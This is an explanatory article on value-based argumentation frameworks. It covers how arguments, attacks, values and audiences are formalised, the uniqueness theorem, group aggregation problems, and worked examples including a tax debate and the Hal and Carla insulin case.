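# Value-based argumentation frameworks and rational moral disagreement

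## How arguments, attacks, values and audiences are modelled

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) is a formal model of a dispute. It lists the arguments people have put forward, records which arguments attack which others, and labels each one with the value it serves, such as equality or comfort. For any ranking of those values, it yields the set of arguments that someone with that ranking can consistently hold. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon first proposed the model in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) and described it more fully a year later in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. The model belongs to computational argumentation, a part of AI research that treats arguments as mathematical objects. Researchers have since applied it to property law, the choice of drugs for a patient, public consultation on policy, and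 moral dilemmas.

Some disagreements persist even though nobody has made a mistake. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of Trevor and Katie, two colleagues in Liverpool who have to get to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because the plane is quickest, while Katie wants to take the train because it is much more pleasant. Neither disputes the other's reason, but they still disagree because Trevor cares more about speed and Katie cares more about comfort.

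Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain this with an idea from the philosopher John Searle, "direction of fit". Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a dispute over facts has a right answer that enough information would reveal. When people make decisions, they instead try to make the world fit what they want. Several futures are open to them, and they want different things. Searle concluded that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree.

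The focus on the audience comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. *The New Rhetoric*, which he wrote with Olbrechts-Tyteca, treats argumentation as "relative to the audience to be influenced" because it aims to win the agreement of particular people, so its force depends on what they value. Perelman had lawsuits in mind, where both sides may argue soundly and the judge must still decide, guided by the values the law is meant to protect.

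### Arguments and attacks

Bench-Capon based his model on the argumentation framework in Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung left out everything inside an argument, including its premises and wording, and kept only its relations to other arguments. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of attacks, where an attack is an objection by one argument to another. It can be drawn as a diagram, with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks.

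His example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. She complains that his government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise hers. He replies that her government does not recognise his either. She answers that his is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. The framework has three arguments and three attacks. The complaint and the reply attack each other, and the terrorism charge attacks the reply.

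Dung then asks which arguments a reasonable person could hold together, and he builds the answer up in stages. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set contains an answer to every objection against it: whenever something attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it. In plain terms, an admissible set is a position that hangs together and can meet every objection out of its own resources. A *preferred extension*, finally, is an admissible set that has gone as far as it can, so that no bigger admissible set contains it. (It need not have the most members of any admissible set. It only has to be impossible to enlarge.)

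In the quarrel, his reply is not admissible on its own, because the complaint and the terrorism charge both attack it and it attacks only the complaint in return. The complaint and the terrorism charge are admissible together, because the only argument that attacks either of them is his reply, which they attack back. His reply cannot be added to this set without conflict, so her two arguments form the only preferred extension.

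A framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is the set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is a relation in which attacks(A, B) means that A attacks B. An argument A is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every B in AR with attacks(B, A), there is a C in S with attacks(C, B).

Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, but it may be empty and there may be several. In a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, accepting one means rejecting the argument it attacks, which leaves the third free to attack the first. The only admissible set is therefore the empty one. Dung illustrates the case of several extensions with a stock example about Richard Nixon, who as a Republican is presumably not a pacifist and as a Quaker presumably is one. The two arguments attack each other, so either can be accepted, but not both. This gives two preferred extensions,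 and nothing in the diagram favours either.

Bench-Capon sees no problem with a model that accepts either position on a question of fact, since observation has to settle the matter. On a question of what to do, there may be nothing left to observe, and such a model leaves out what moves people to choose one side. Dung's model also assumes that an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds. But Katie can fully accept Trevor's argument for the plane, which counts against taking the train, and still book a train ticket.

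### Values, and who ranks them

Bench-Capon wants to capture arguments of the form "in these circumstances, do this, because it would promote that good." He lists the possible objections: the circumstances are different, the action would not promote the good, another action that rules out the proposed one would promote the same good, the good is not worth promoting, or an incompatible action would promote a different good that matters more. He assumes that everyone in the dispute accepts every value in it as a real good, so the model excludes the objection that a good is not worth promoting. He concentrates on the relative weight of the goods.

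A value here is a social or personal good that people want for its own sake. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give liberty, equality and fraternity as model cases, and they warn against confusing a value with a numerical score for an argument's strength or probability. A value also differs from a goal. Trevor and Katie, for example, share the goal of being in Paris and differ only over the values attached to the two ways of getting there. The model has no fixed list of values, so the modeller chooses them, and the choice affects the results. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, a few researchers have borrowed lists from psychology, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but most still choose values to suit the problem.

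Formally, a VAF is a five-tuple ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩. AR and attacks are as in Dung, except that no argument may attack itself. V is a non-empty set of values. The function val assigns each argument in AR exactly one value in V, the one that accepting the argument would promote or defend. P is the set of possible audiences. Allowing only one value per argument is restrictive, since an argument for taking the train might rest on both comfort and cost. Later researchers have generalised the model to allow several values per argument.

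An audience here is anyone who judges the arguments by a given ranking of the values. People with the same ranking count as one audience, and a person who changes her ranking becomes a different audience. A ranking must not place any value above itself or place two values above each other, and if it places one value above a second and the second above a third, it must also place the first above the third. There are two complete rankings of two values, six of three values and 120 of five.

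Bench-Capon's 2002 paper used a single preference relation where the 2003 version has P, the set of audiences, so each new ranking made a new framework. With P, one framework can represent the whole dispute, and the parties differ only in which member of P they are. Neither version requires a person to rank every value. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) makes this explicit by defining an audience as a possibly incomplete ranking and a "specific audience" as a complete one. Someone who ranks liberty and equality above order, but has no view on which of the two ranks higher, is compatible with two specific audiences.

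### When an attack becomes a defeat

Bench-Capon's central addition to Dung's framework is the rule that argument A *defeats* argument B for an audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. Formally, the condition is `attacks(A, B) and not valpref(val(B), val(A))`, where val gives an argument's value and valpref represents the audience's preferences.

An attack fails only if the audience strictly prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. It succeeds if the audience ranks the attacker's value higher, if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has stated no preference between the two values. A person who wants to keep an argument despite an objection therefore has to commit to a ranking that protects it. If the audience has stated no preferences, every attack succeeds and the VAF reduces to an ordinary Dung framework.

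Dung's other notions all carry over, with "defeats" replacing "attacks", and each is now relative to an audience. A person may therefore accept both an argument and another that attacks it, provided the attack fails for her. Bench-Capon and colleagues gloss this as "even though y, I will accept x". Katie, for example, accepts that the plane is quicker but still takes the train. Since she cannot take both, the 2007 paper adds that an audience should act only on its *effective* arguments, meaning accepted arguments none of whose own attacks fail. Katie accepts the argument for the plane, but it is not effective because its attack on the argument for the train fails.

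How to treat a failed attack is a design choice, and *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) sets out the alternatives. The VAF deletes the attack, so each audience's defeats are always a subset of the original attacks. Some other treatments of preferences reverse it, so that the attacked argument defeats its attacker. Reversal can create a defeat where there was no attack in that direction.

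Audiences are not free to select whatever arguments they like, either, because they compare values rather than single arguments. Attacks by comfort arguments on speed arguments therefore either all succeed or all fail. Katie cannot dismiss one speed objection to her comfort and accept another. Sadowski and Chudziak measured how tight this constraint is. They took frameworks with randomly drawn attacks, marked each attack at random as succeeding or failing, and checked whether any assignment of values plus a single ranking could reproduce the marks. This was possible for 54.9 percent of frameworks with three arguments, 20.3 percent with four and 4.1 percent with five. They call this a null model, and real debates are not random graphs. Still, the figures are evidence against the worry that a value ranking can rationalise any pattern of likes and dislikes. That worry has more force if the person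 may also choose which value each argument promotes after seeing the result.

### From a ranking to a position

Working out what an audience accepts means deleting the attacks that fail for that audience and then evaluating the plain Dung framework that remains. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) gives an example with four arguments, a, b, c and d, each with its own value. Arguments a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Three agents share these arguments and attacks, but each states a different preference between two values and reaches a different position. The agent who prefers a's value to b's deletes the attack of b on a and accepts a and d. The agent with the opposite preference deletes the attack of a on b and accepts b and d. The third prefers c's value to d's, deletes the attack of d on c, and accepts a, c and d.

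In the second step a procedure that Bench-Capon calls EXTEND computes the position:

1. Accept every argument that no remaining argument defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted one defeats.
3. Remove all of these from the diagram, with their arrows, and go back to the start with what is left. Stop when a round accepts nothing new.

The position consists of every argument that EXTEND accepts. An argument that nothing defeats must be accepted, since there is no objection to answer, and any argument it defeats must be rejected. Removing the rejected arguments may leave others with no attackers, and these are accepted because the arguments accepted earlier defend them. If no cycle of attacks remains after the deletions, EXTEND finds the only preferred extension, in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

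Bench-Capon and Atkinson model the Paris trip, a fuller example, with six arguments. One is that Katie should take the train for comfort, and another is that she should fly for speed. The same two apply to Trevor. The last two are that both should take the train, or that both should fly, to spare them the boredom of travelling alone. Any two arguments that recommend incompatible bookings attack each other, which makes fourteen attacks. Katie ranks comfort first, company second and speed last, so six of the fourteen fail for her. In the first round nothing defeats the two comfort arguments, so she accepts them, and they defeat both speed arguments and the argument for flying together. In the second round she accepts the one remaining argument, for taking the train together, so her position consists of the three train arguments.

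In one version of the story, Trevor ranks company first, speed second and comfort last. With this ranking, EXTEND stops at once with nothing accepted, because every argument has a successful attacker. The two company arguments, "both by train" and "both by plane", attack each other and promote the same value, so no ranking of values can break the tie. Trevor therefore has two preferred extensions, one for each way of travelling together. A cycle of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value is called a *single-valued cycle*. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign that the reasoning behind the arguments is flawed and that somebody should have resolved it before the debate began. In a framework without single-valued cycles, each complete ranking yields exactly one position.

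### Three arguments, two audiences

A smaller example in the 2003 paper shows what does and does not change with the ranking. It has three arguments, A, B and C, and two values, which Bench-Capon calls red and blue. A is red, and B and C are blue. A attacks B, and B attacks C.

The first audience ranks red above blue. A's attack on B succeeds because the audience does not prefer B's value, and B's attack on C succeeds because the two share a value. There are therefore no failed attacks to delete. EXTEND accepts A, which has no attackers, and rejects B. C then has no remaining attacker, so the next round accepts it. The position is {A, C}.

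If the audience now ranks blue above red, A's attack on B fails because this audience strictly prefers B's value, and the arrow is removed. B's attack on C remains because both arguments are blue, so neither has a preferred value. EXTEND accepts A and B in the first round and rejects C, so the position is {A, B}. A is accepted but not effective, because its only attack failed.

| Argument | Value | Red ranked first | Blue ranked first | Status |
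|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | accepted | accepted | objectively acceptable |
| B | blue | rejected | accepted | subjectively acceptable |
| C | blue | accepted | rejected | subjectively acceptable |

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, as both audiences here accept A. It is *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience accepts it. Read literally, that definition also covers A, but Bench-Capon uses the term for arguments like B and C, which some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is *indefensible*. The example has no indefensible argument, but it would if A also attacked a fourth argument, D, which is red. Every audience accepts A, and a red argument's attack on another red argument succeeds under any ranking, so every audience would reject D.

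The objectively acceptable arguments can differ from those that Dung's framework accepts. Without the colours, the example has a single preferred extension, {A, C}, yet the blue-first audience rejects C. An argument can also be objectively acceptable when Dung's framework does not accept it. Suppose C also attacks A, so that the three arguments form a ring. Dung's framework then accepts none of them. For the red-first audience, C's attack on A fails because A's value outranks C's, and the position is still {A, C}. For the blue-first audience, C's attack on A succeeds, but A's attack on B fails, so B is accepted and defeats C, which makes A acceptable again. Every audience therefore accepts A. Bench-Capon's main moral case, a diabetic who takes another person's insulin to stay alive, relies on conclusions that survive in this way.

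An argument is "objectively" acceptable if it is acceptable under every ranking of the values, given a particular set of arguments and attacks, but it may still be false. Any argument that nobody has attacked is objectively acceptable, however implausible, because no audience has a reason to reject it. One new objection can remove that status. Bench-Capon assumes throughout that the disputants already agree on which arguments are in play and which attack which, and the status depends on that agreement.

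An argument's status also depends on how values are assigned. In the ring, A is acceptable under every ranking only because B and C share a value. If C instead had a third value, say green, an audience that ranked green first would reject A, because B could no longer defeat C and C would defeat A. A would then be only subjectively acceptable. Bench-Capon concludes that, in general, an attacked argument can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. Otherwise some audience will rank the attacker's value highest, and nothing will stop the attack. A modeller who sorts a debate's arguments into a few broad values will tend to find more consensus than one who draws finer distinctions.

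Even with those limits, the status is some evidence against the charge of relativism that theories of this kind attract. Many argumentation theorists have made this charge against Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, on the ground that a theory centred on the audience lets the preferences of the crowd replace reasons. Scott (2024), in *What Makes an Argument Strong?*, defends them by pointing out that Perelman kept a notion of truth, reserving the word for theses that have survived extensive criticism from various perspectives. In a VAF, the audience can only make an attack fail by ranking the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It cannot add or withdraw arguments, reject an argument that nothing attacks, or save an argument from an accepted attacker with the same value.

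Finding out what a given audience accepts is quick, but checking across all audiences may be slow. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. No known method for either kind of problem is fast on every large case. The obvious method, running EXTEND once per ranking of the values, needs more than three million runs for ten values. Bench-Capon replies that real disputes seldom involve so many values, and that many come down to a clash between two principles, which needs only two runs.

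## The tax debate: how rational people can keep disagreeing

In Bench-Capon's example of a political debate, one side wants to raise taxes to promote social equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both accept that higher taxes would make people more equal and that lower taxes would encourage business, and both value equality and enterprise. They want opposite policies because one side cares more about equality and the other more about enterprise.

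A VAF can represent the debate with only two arguments. Raise promotes equality, and Lower promotes enterprise. A government cannot both raise and lower taxes, so each argument attacks the other. For an audience that ranks equality first, Raise's attack succeeds and Lower's fails, so the audience's position is {Raise}. The position of an audience that ranks enterprise first is {Lower}. Without the values, both sets are preferred extensions of the same Dung framework, which gives no reason to choose one over the other.

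In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon distinguishes this kind of dispute from disagreements that arise because one person lacks information, cannot draw an inference, or refuses to accept what the other has shown. Education, explanation or goodwill can resolve those disagreements, but would not help in the tax debate. His other example is the funding of British universities. Academics argue that they need more money to maintain standards, and the government objects that this would mean raising taxes. The government thinks this objection is decisive. The academics accept that it is an objection but do not think it defeats their argument, because they value standards more than whatever keeping taxes unchanged promotes.

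### One position for each ordering

The central theorem about VAFs is that if a framework contains no single-valued cycle, each complete ordering of its values gives exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty. Bench-Capon's proof first shows that the ordering breaks every cycle of attacks, and then that a framework without cycles has only one preferred extension.

Every cycle contains at least two values, and the audience ranks one of them, v, below the others. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with value v must attack an argument with a different value, since otherwise every argument in the cycle would have value v. The audience prefers that other value to v, so the attack fails and its arrow is removed. Every cycle loses at least one arrow this way, and removing arrows cannot create new cycles, so no cycles remain.

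The remaining graph has at least one argument with no defeaters. We can find one by starting at any argument and repeatedly moving to an argument that defeats the current one. This walk must stop because there are finitely many arguments and revisiting one would create a cycle.

Let E be any preferred extension and u an argument that nothing defeats. If u defeated a member of E, some member of E would have to defeat u in return, and none can. Adding u to E therefore causes no conflict. Since E cannot be enlarged, it must already contain u and exclude everything u defeats. The same reasoning covers every later round of EXTEND, the procedure that accepts undefeated arguments, rejects what they defeat and repeats. Any defeater of an argument accepted in a later round is already excluded from E and defeated by a member of E. EXTEND continues until it has accepted or rejected every argument, so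 E must be exactly the set it accepts. Dung proved that at least one preferred extension always exists, so there is exactly one.

The ordering has to be complete, because otherwise a cycle may have no value that the audience ranks below all the others, and the first step can fail. For a voter who cannot choose between equality and enterprise, both attacks succeed, and the voter has two preferred extensions, {Raise} and {Lower}. Bench-Capon and colleagues stated the theorem in 2007 for complete orderings only.

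An audience's position therefore depends only on the graph, the value labels and the ordering. Two people with complete orderings who share the graph and the labels can reach different positions only if they rank two values differently and an argument labelled with one attacks an argument labelled with the other. Otherwise they delete the same arrows and accept the same arguments. An analyst can therefore trace their disagreement to particular comparisons of values.

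### Different rankings, same conclusion

People with different value orderings can still reach the same position. Bench-Capon shows this with two values, v1 and v2, and a ring of four arguments in which a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a.

Suppose first that the values alternate, so that a and c promote v1 while b and d promote v2. An audience that ranks v1 first ignores b's attack on c and d's attack on a. Nothing then defeats a or c, and they defeat b and d, so the position is {a, c}. An audience that ranks v2 first ignores the other two attacks and accepts {b, d}, so the two audiences accept no argument in common.

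The same ring can instead have its values in adjacent pairs, with a and b promoting v1 and c and d promoting v2. The attacks of a on b and of c on d then succeed for every audience, because the two arguments in each attack promote the same value. For an audience that ranks v1 first, d's attack on a fails, so the audience accepts a, rejects b, accepts c because its only attacker is rejected, and rejects d. For an audience that ranks v2 first, b's attack on c fails, so the audience accepts c, rejects d, accepts a and rejects b. Both audiences accept {a, c}.

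| Values in the ring | v1 ranked first | v2 ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating: a, c promote v1; b, d promote v2 | {a, c} | {b, d} |
| Adjacent: a, b promote v1; c, d promote v2 | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Unbalanced: a, b, c promote v1; d promotes v2 | {a, c} | {b, d} |

The result depends on which attacks in the ring fail under an audience's value ordering. When an attack fails, its target has no remaining attacker, so the audience accepts that argument and then every second argument until the next failed attack. When adjacent pairs of arguments share a value, the attack on a fails under one ordering and the attack on c under the other, and both orderings lead to {a, c}. In the unbalanced ring, which Bench-Capon also considers, the attack on a fails under one ordering and the attack on d under the other, so the audiences disagree again.

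### Why the disagreement counts as rational

The theorem identifies where two parties differ, but the claim that neither is irrational comes from philosophy. Perelman wrote that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". In his view, they argue about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what the values mean and how to describe the facts. A VAF models only the relative weight of the ends and assumes the parties have settled the rest.

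Searle's idea of direction of fit gives a reason for treating that weight differently. Letting hopes influence a belief about the effect of last year's tax cut is wishful thinking, but values, interests and even tastes can properly influence a decision about next year's taxes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that a person who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate may seem strange but is not irrational, and they take the same view of someone who prefers equality to economic growth.

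Atkinson and Bench-Capon also apply the idea to judges, whose decisions have both directions of fit. A judge must make her decision consistent with past cases, but where those leave the matter open, she tries to make the law what she thinks it should be. According to figures they cite, the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four. The judges in the minority publish their reasons, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon see no grounds for calling them irrational.

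The comparison with ice cream is the weak point in this argument, since few people regard their view of equality as a taste. Searle himself held that some reasons bind a rational agent whatever she desires, though *Rational action entails rational desire* (2003), a critical review of his work, disputes this. If Searle is right, an ordering of values that ignores such a reason is open to rational criticism. In the symposium *Rationality in action*, the philosopher Barry Smith also objects that Searle's distinction between observer-dependent and observer-independent facts is ill suited to moral concepts. Direction of fit explains why values may influence decisions, but it does not show that every ranking of values is equally good.

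### Whether an ordering can be mistaken

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist may say that in a country where many families cannot heat their homes, equality really matters more than enterprise. On this view, a voter who ranks enterprise first is mistaken, much as she would be if she had the growth figures wrong. Her conclusion is wrong even if she reasons perfectly from that ranking. If the realist is right, at least one side of the tax debate starts from a false ranking, and the VAF does not show which.

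One reply is that a person can be rational and wrong. A doctor who reasons well from a misleading test result makes a wrong diagnosis without being irrational, and the same may be true of a voter whose experience has given her a mistaken ranking of values. This reply lets us keep calling both sides rational, but we have to give up the idea that neither has made a mistake.

Defenders can also bring criticism of orderings inside the model, since the set of audiences does not have to include every possible ordering. Atkinson and Bench-Capon already restrict it for matters of fact by assigning factual arguments the value truth and requiring every audience to rank truth first. A realist could go further and admit only the orderings she believes to be correct. If a single complete ordering is left, the theorem gives a single position and the disagreement disappears. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also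 list seventeen critical questions for testing an argument about what to do, including whether the value it promotes is legitimate. A debater could use that question to challenge an argument that supports a tax because it would humiliate the rich, although the 2003 model leaves out such objections.

People can also argue about the ordering itself. Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, extends Dung's theory with arguments that claim a preference between other arguments and attack the attacks between them. "Equality matters more than enterprise" would attack the attack of Lower on Raise, and the opposite preference would attack the attack of Raise on Lower. The two preference arguments also attack each other, and people can bring further arguments for or against each. People then have to defend their orderings. If neither side has further arguments, however,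 the deadlock recurs between the two preference arguments.

This option also fits better with what Searle thought about preferences. He held that people usually arrive at a ranking by thinking a decision through, rather than starting with one, and Bench-Capon and colleagues built their 2007 account on that idea. If people reason their way to a ranking, they can reason badly. In the 2007 paper's example, a politician leaves every argument for higher taxes out of her programme because tax rises lose votes, and her ranking of values then emerges from the arguments she keeps. The procedure requires her to be consistent, but a critic could still object to how she reached her ranking.

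All these replies make the framework compatible with moral realism, but none supports the claim that both sides of the tax debate are right by their own standards and that nothing more can be said. Anyone who restricts the audiences has to decide which value orderings to admit, and the model provides no criterion for deciding. The conclusion that neither side is at fault requires the extra premise that more than one ordering is reasonable.

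John Rawls argued for that premise without denying moral truth. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he describes the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary obstacles that prevent careful and sincere people from agreeing. The evidence is often complex, and people who agree about which considerations are relevant may still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague, and a person's whole life experience affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. Someone who grew up in a family business and someone who grew up on benefits may rank enterprise and equality differently even if there is a correct ranking and both are looking for it.

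Rawls's account also counts against the model, because most of his burdens of judgment affect more than how people order their values. Vague concepts make it unclear which value an argument promotes, and complex evidence makes it unclear whether one argument is an objection to another. Defenders can reply that a VAF is meant to isolate one source of disagreement, and that people can add their doubts about evidence to the graph as further arguments, but adding them works only if the parties then agree on the larger graph.

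The assumption of a shared graph matters a great deal. Suppose someone adds a third argument (Jobs) to the tax debate, that raising taxes would cost the poorest workers their jobs. Jobs attacks Raise, and both promote equality, so the attack succeeds under either ordering. Every audience now accepts Jobs and Lower and rejects Raise, so the original disagreement ends without anyone changing her ranking. If only one of two voters believes Jobs, they can both rank equality first and still vote for opposite policies. Anyone who inferred their orderings from their votes would get one of them wrong. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, also assume a shared graph but call this restrictive, because people often disagree about which arguments are in play and which values they promote.

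In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann considers two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. He proved that their estimates of how likely an event is must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, which means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. This result might seem to rule out lasting disagreement.

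In the proof, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she knows only which cell she is in. If the estimates are common knowledge, there is a set of states, M, that consists of whole cells for each person, and the first person's estimate is the same number, p, in all of her cells within M. The probability of the event given M is an average over those cells, so it is also p. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate, q, is also the probability given M. Because the two started with the same probabilities, they assign the event the same probability given M, so p equals q.

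In the tax debate, Aumann's theorem applies only to predictions. Voters who start with the same probabilities and fully know each other's estimates of what a tax cut would do to enterprise cannot keep disagreeing about that effect. This gives some support to Bench-Capon's assumption that the two sides agree on the effects. But two people who agree on the probability of every outcome can still choose different policies because they want different outcomes, so defenders of the framework can say that Aumann's result does not rule out disagreement over values.

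A moral realist need not accept that reply. If "equality matters more than enterprise" is a claim about how things are, people can assign it a probability, and Aumann's theorem applies to it. Defenders would then have to argue that real people start with different probabilities and seldom have common knowledge of each other's estimates. Both points are plausible, but they apply equally to disputes about facts, so they don't show that disagreement about values is special. Whether it is special depends on whether a ranking of values is a belief, which the mathematics of VAFs cannot settle.

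### When a group needs one decision

Voters can keep disagreeing about taxes, but the government has to set a rate. Lisowski and colleagues studied how a group whose members rank values differently can arrive at one set of defeats. The group can combine the members' orderings into one and work out which attacks succeed under it. Or it can vote on the attacks one by one, using each member's defeat graph, which shows the attacks that succeed for that member.

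In their example, three experts must decide whether to ban diesel cars. The ban promotes environmental responsibility. One objection, based on social fairness, is that artisans cannot afford to change their cars. A proposal to subsidise electric cars for artisans, also based on fairness, answers that objection. An argument based on economic viability, that no money is available, attacks the proposal. Three more arguments concern charging stations and the priority of health over the economy. The experts rank the four values as follows.

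| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy | infrastructure | fairness | environment |
| Expert 2 | economy | environment | fairness | infrastructure |
| Expert 3 | fairness | environment | economy | infrastructure |

Lisowski and colleagues combine these orderings with the Borda rule, which gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Economy gets seven points, fairness five, environment four and infrastructure two. A majority vote on the attacks gives the same defeats here. The argument about money therefore stands and defeats the subsidy argument. The artisans' objection then stands too, so the panel rejects the ban.

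Yet two of the three experts accept the ban by their own orderings. Expert 2 ranks the environment above fairness, so the artisans' objection fails for her. Expert 3 ranks fairness first, so the argument about money cannot defeat the subsidy, and the subsidy answers the artisans. The panel as a whole rejects the ban because a different majority supports each of the two crucial attacks. Experts 1 and 3 support the artisans' objection to the ban, while experts 1 and 2 support the objection to the subsidy. Lisowski and colleagues relate their problem to the discursive dilemma, in which a group's votes on the reasons for a conclusion conflict with its votes on the conclusion.

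Voting on attacks can also produce a result that fits no ordering of values. Take three arguments in a ring, each attacking the next and each with its own value. Suppose that exactly one attack succeeds for each of three people, and that it is a different attack for each person. Each person's view follows from a consistent ordering, but every attack has only one supporter out of three, so a majority vote deletes them all. For all three attacks to fail, each value would have to outrank the one before it all the way around the ring, which no ordering allows. The group would accept three arguments that attack one another, and no ranking of values could justify this.

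Lisowski and colleagues prove that the problem is general when there are three or more values. No voting method can meet four conditions at once: the result always fits some ordering of the values, an attack that succeeds for every member succeeds for the group, the group's decision on each attack depends only on which members it succeeds for, and no single member always gets her way. Their proof uses a framework with one argument for each value, in which every argument attacks every other. In that framework, a set of defeats amounts to an ordering, so a method that met all four conditions would also combine rankings in a way that Kenneth Arrow proved impossible in 1951.

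Combining the orderings first avoids results that no ordering can justify, but the outcome can then depend on comparisons that make no difference to any member's own defeats. Lisowski and colleagues rerun the diesel example with expert 2's two lowest values swapped, a change they treat as leaving her defeats the same. Environment and fairness now tie on four points, and the tie-breaking rule puts environment ahead. The artisans' objection therefore fails, and the panel accepts the ban. Among methods that respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship avoids this problem in general.

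They propose asking each member which attacks succeed, inferring an ordering from each member's answers, combining the inferred orderings and applying the result to the original framework. The outcome then always fits an ordering. Someone has to decide in advance which framework to use and which ordering to infer when several fit a member's answers. As the diesel example shows, the second choice can change the verdict.

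The tax debate avoids these difficulties because it involves only two values. Each voter's defeats reveal her whole ordering, and an odd number of voters can settle by majority whether equality or enterprise comes first, so both methods give the same answer. With a third value, such as liberty, majorities may prefer equality to enterprise, enterprise to liberty and liberty to equality. The group then has no ordering to which the uniqueness theorem could apply.

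## Hal, Carla and the insulin: conclusions that every ordering accepts

In the tax debate, people who rank two values differently want opposite policies. Bench-Capon uses the case of Hal and Carla to show that people with opposite rankings can also be committed to the same conclusion. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, but he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The philosopher Jules Coleman discussed the case in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), and the legal scholar George Christie returned to it in *The Notion of an Ideal Audience in Legal Argument* (2000). They disagree about whether Hal owes Carla compensation.

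Bench-Capon models their exchange with two values, life and property, and adds the arguments in stages. Each stage has only two orderings to check.

### From three arguments to six

Bench-Capon represents Coleman's position with three arguments. A is the argument that Hal was justified, because a person may use others' property to save his life. B is the objection that it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. C is the reply that Hal has not infringed Carla's rights if he compensates her. A promotes life, while B and C promote property.

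Nothing attacks C, and its attack on B succeeds under either ordering because the two arguments share a value. Both audiences therefore reject B, which leaves A without an attacker, and accept {A, C}. Hal may take the insulin, but he has to pay for it. This agreement depends on C's attack on B. Someone who thinks that ownership includes the right to refuse a sale will deny that paying afterwards answers the objection. Without that attack, an audience that ranks property first accepts B and rejects A.

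Christie did not want to insist on compensation. His argument, D, is that Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die for being poor. He then reasoned that if a poor Hal would owe nothing, a Hal who can afford to pay should owe nothing either. D promotes life and attacks C.

For the life-first audience, D defeats C, so B has no successful attacker. This audience accepts B, but B's attack on A fails because life outranks property, so the position is {A, B, D}. For the property-first audience, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B, so the position is {A, C, D}. Both audiences still accept A, but for different reasons. The life-first audience thinks that Hal's need outweighs Carla's rights, and the property-first audience thinks that payment protects her rights. They now disagree about whether Hal must pay, and the property-first audience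 thinks he must even though it accepts D.

Christie infers that a rich Hal need not pay because a poor Hal would not have to. This is doubtful, since being unable to pay normally excuses only people who are unable to pay. The graph cannot represent this doubt because Dung's model omits the internal structure of arguments. Anyone who rejects the inference has to remove the arrow from D to C, and both audiences then require payment again.

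A defender of compensation might reply to Christie with argument E, that poverty is no defence to theft, since we prosecute the starving when they steal food. E promotes property and attacks D, and A attacks E. The reply does not help, because E's attack on D fails for the life-first audience, and the property-first audience, which accepts E and drops D, already required payment without E.

Bench-Capon concludes that only another argument from life can challenge Christie's position. Argument F, which attacks A, is that Hal is endangering Carla's life by using her insulin. Christie can answer with C, because Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly, presumably in time for her next dose. The full graph has six arguments and seven attacks.

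| Argument | Value | Claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | life | A person may use others' property to save his life | E |
| B | property | It is wrong to infringe another's property rights | A |
| C | property | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | B, F |
| D | life | Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal need not pay | C |
| E | property | Poverty is no defence to theft | D |
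| F | life | Hal is endangering Carla's life | A |

For the life-first audience, the attacks of B on A, E on D and C on F all fail, so D and F have no successful attackers. D defeats C, which lets the audience accept B, and F defeats A, which lets it accept E. Its position is therefore {B, D, E, F}. For the property-first audience, the attacks of D on C and A on E fail, so C and E have no successful attackers. C defeats B and F, and E defeats D, which leaves A undefeated. The position is therefore {A, C, E}.

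| Arguments in play | Life first | Property first | In both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, C} | {A, C} | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} | A, D |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | {B, D, E, F} | {A, C, E} | E |

A no longer belongs to every position, but E now does. People who rank life highest now deny that Hal may save his own life, while people who rank property highest allow it. A and F are both arguments from life, so F defeats A unless F is itself defeated. Only C, an argument from property, attacks F, and it succeeds only if property ranks above life.

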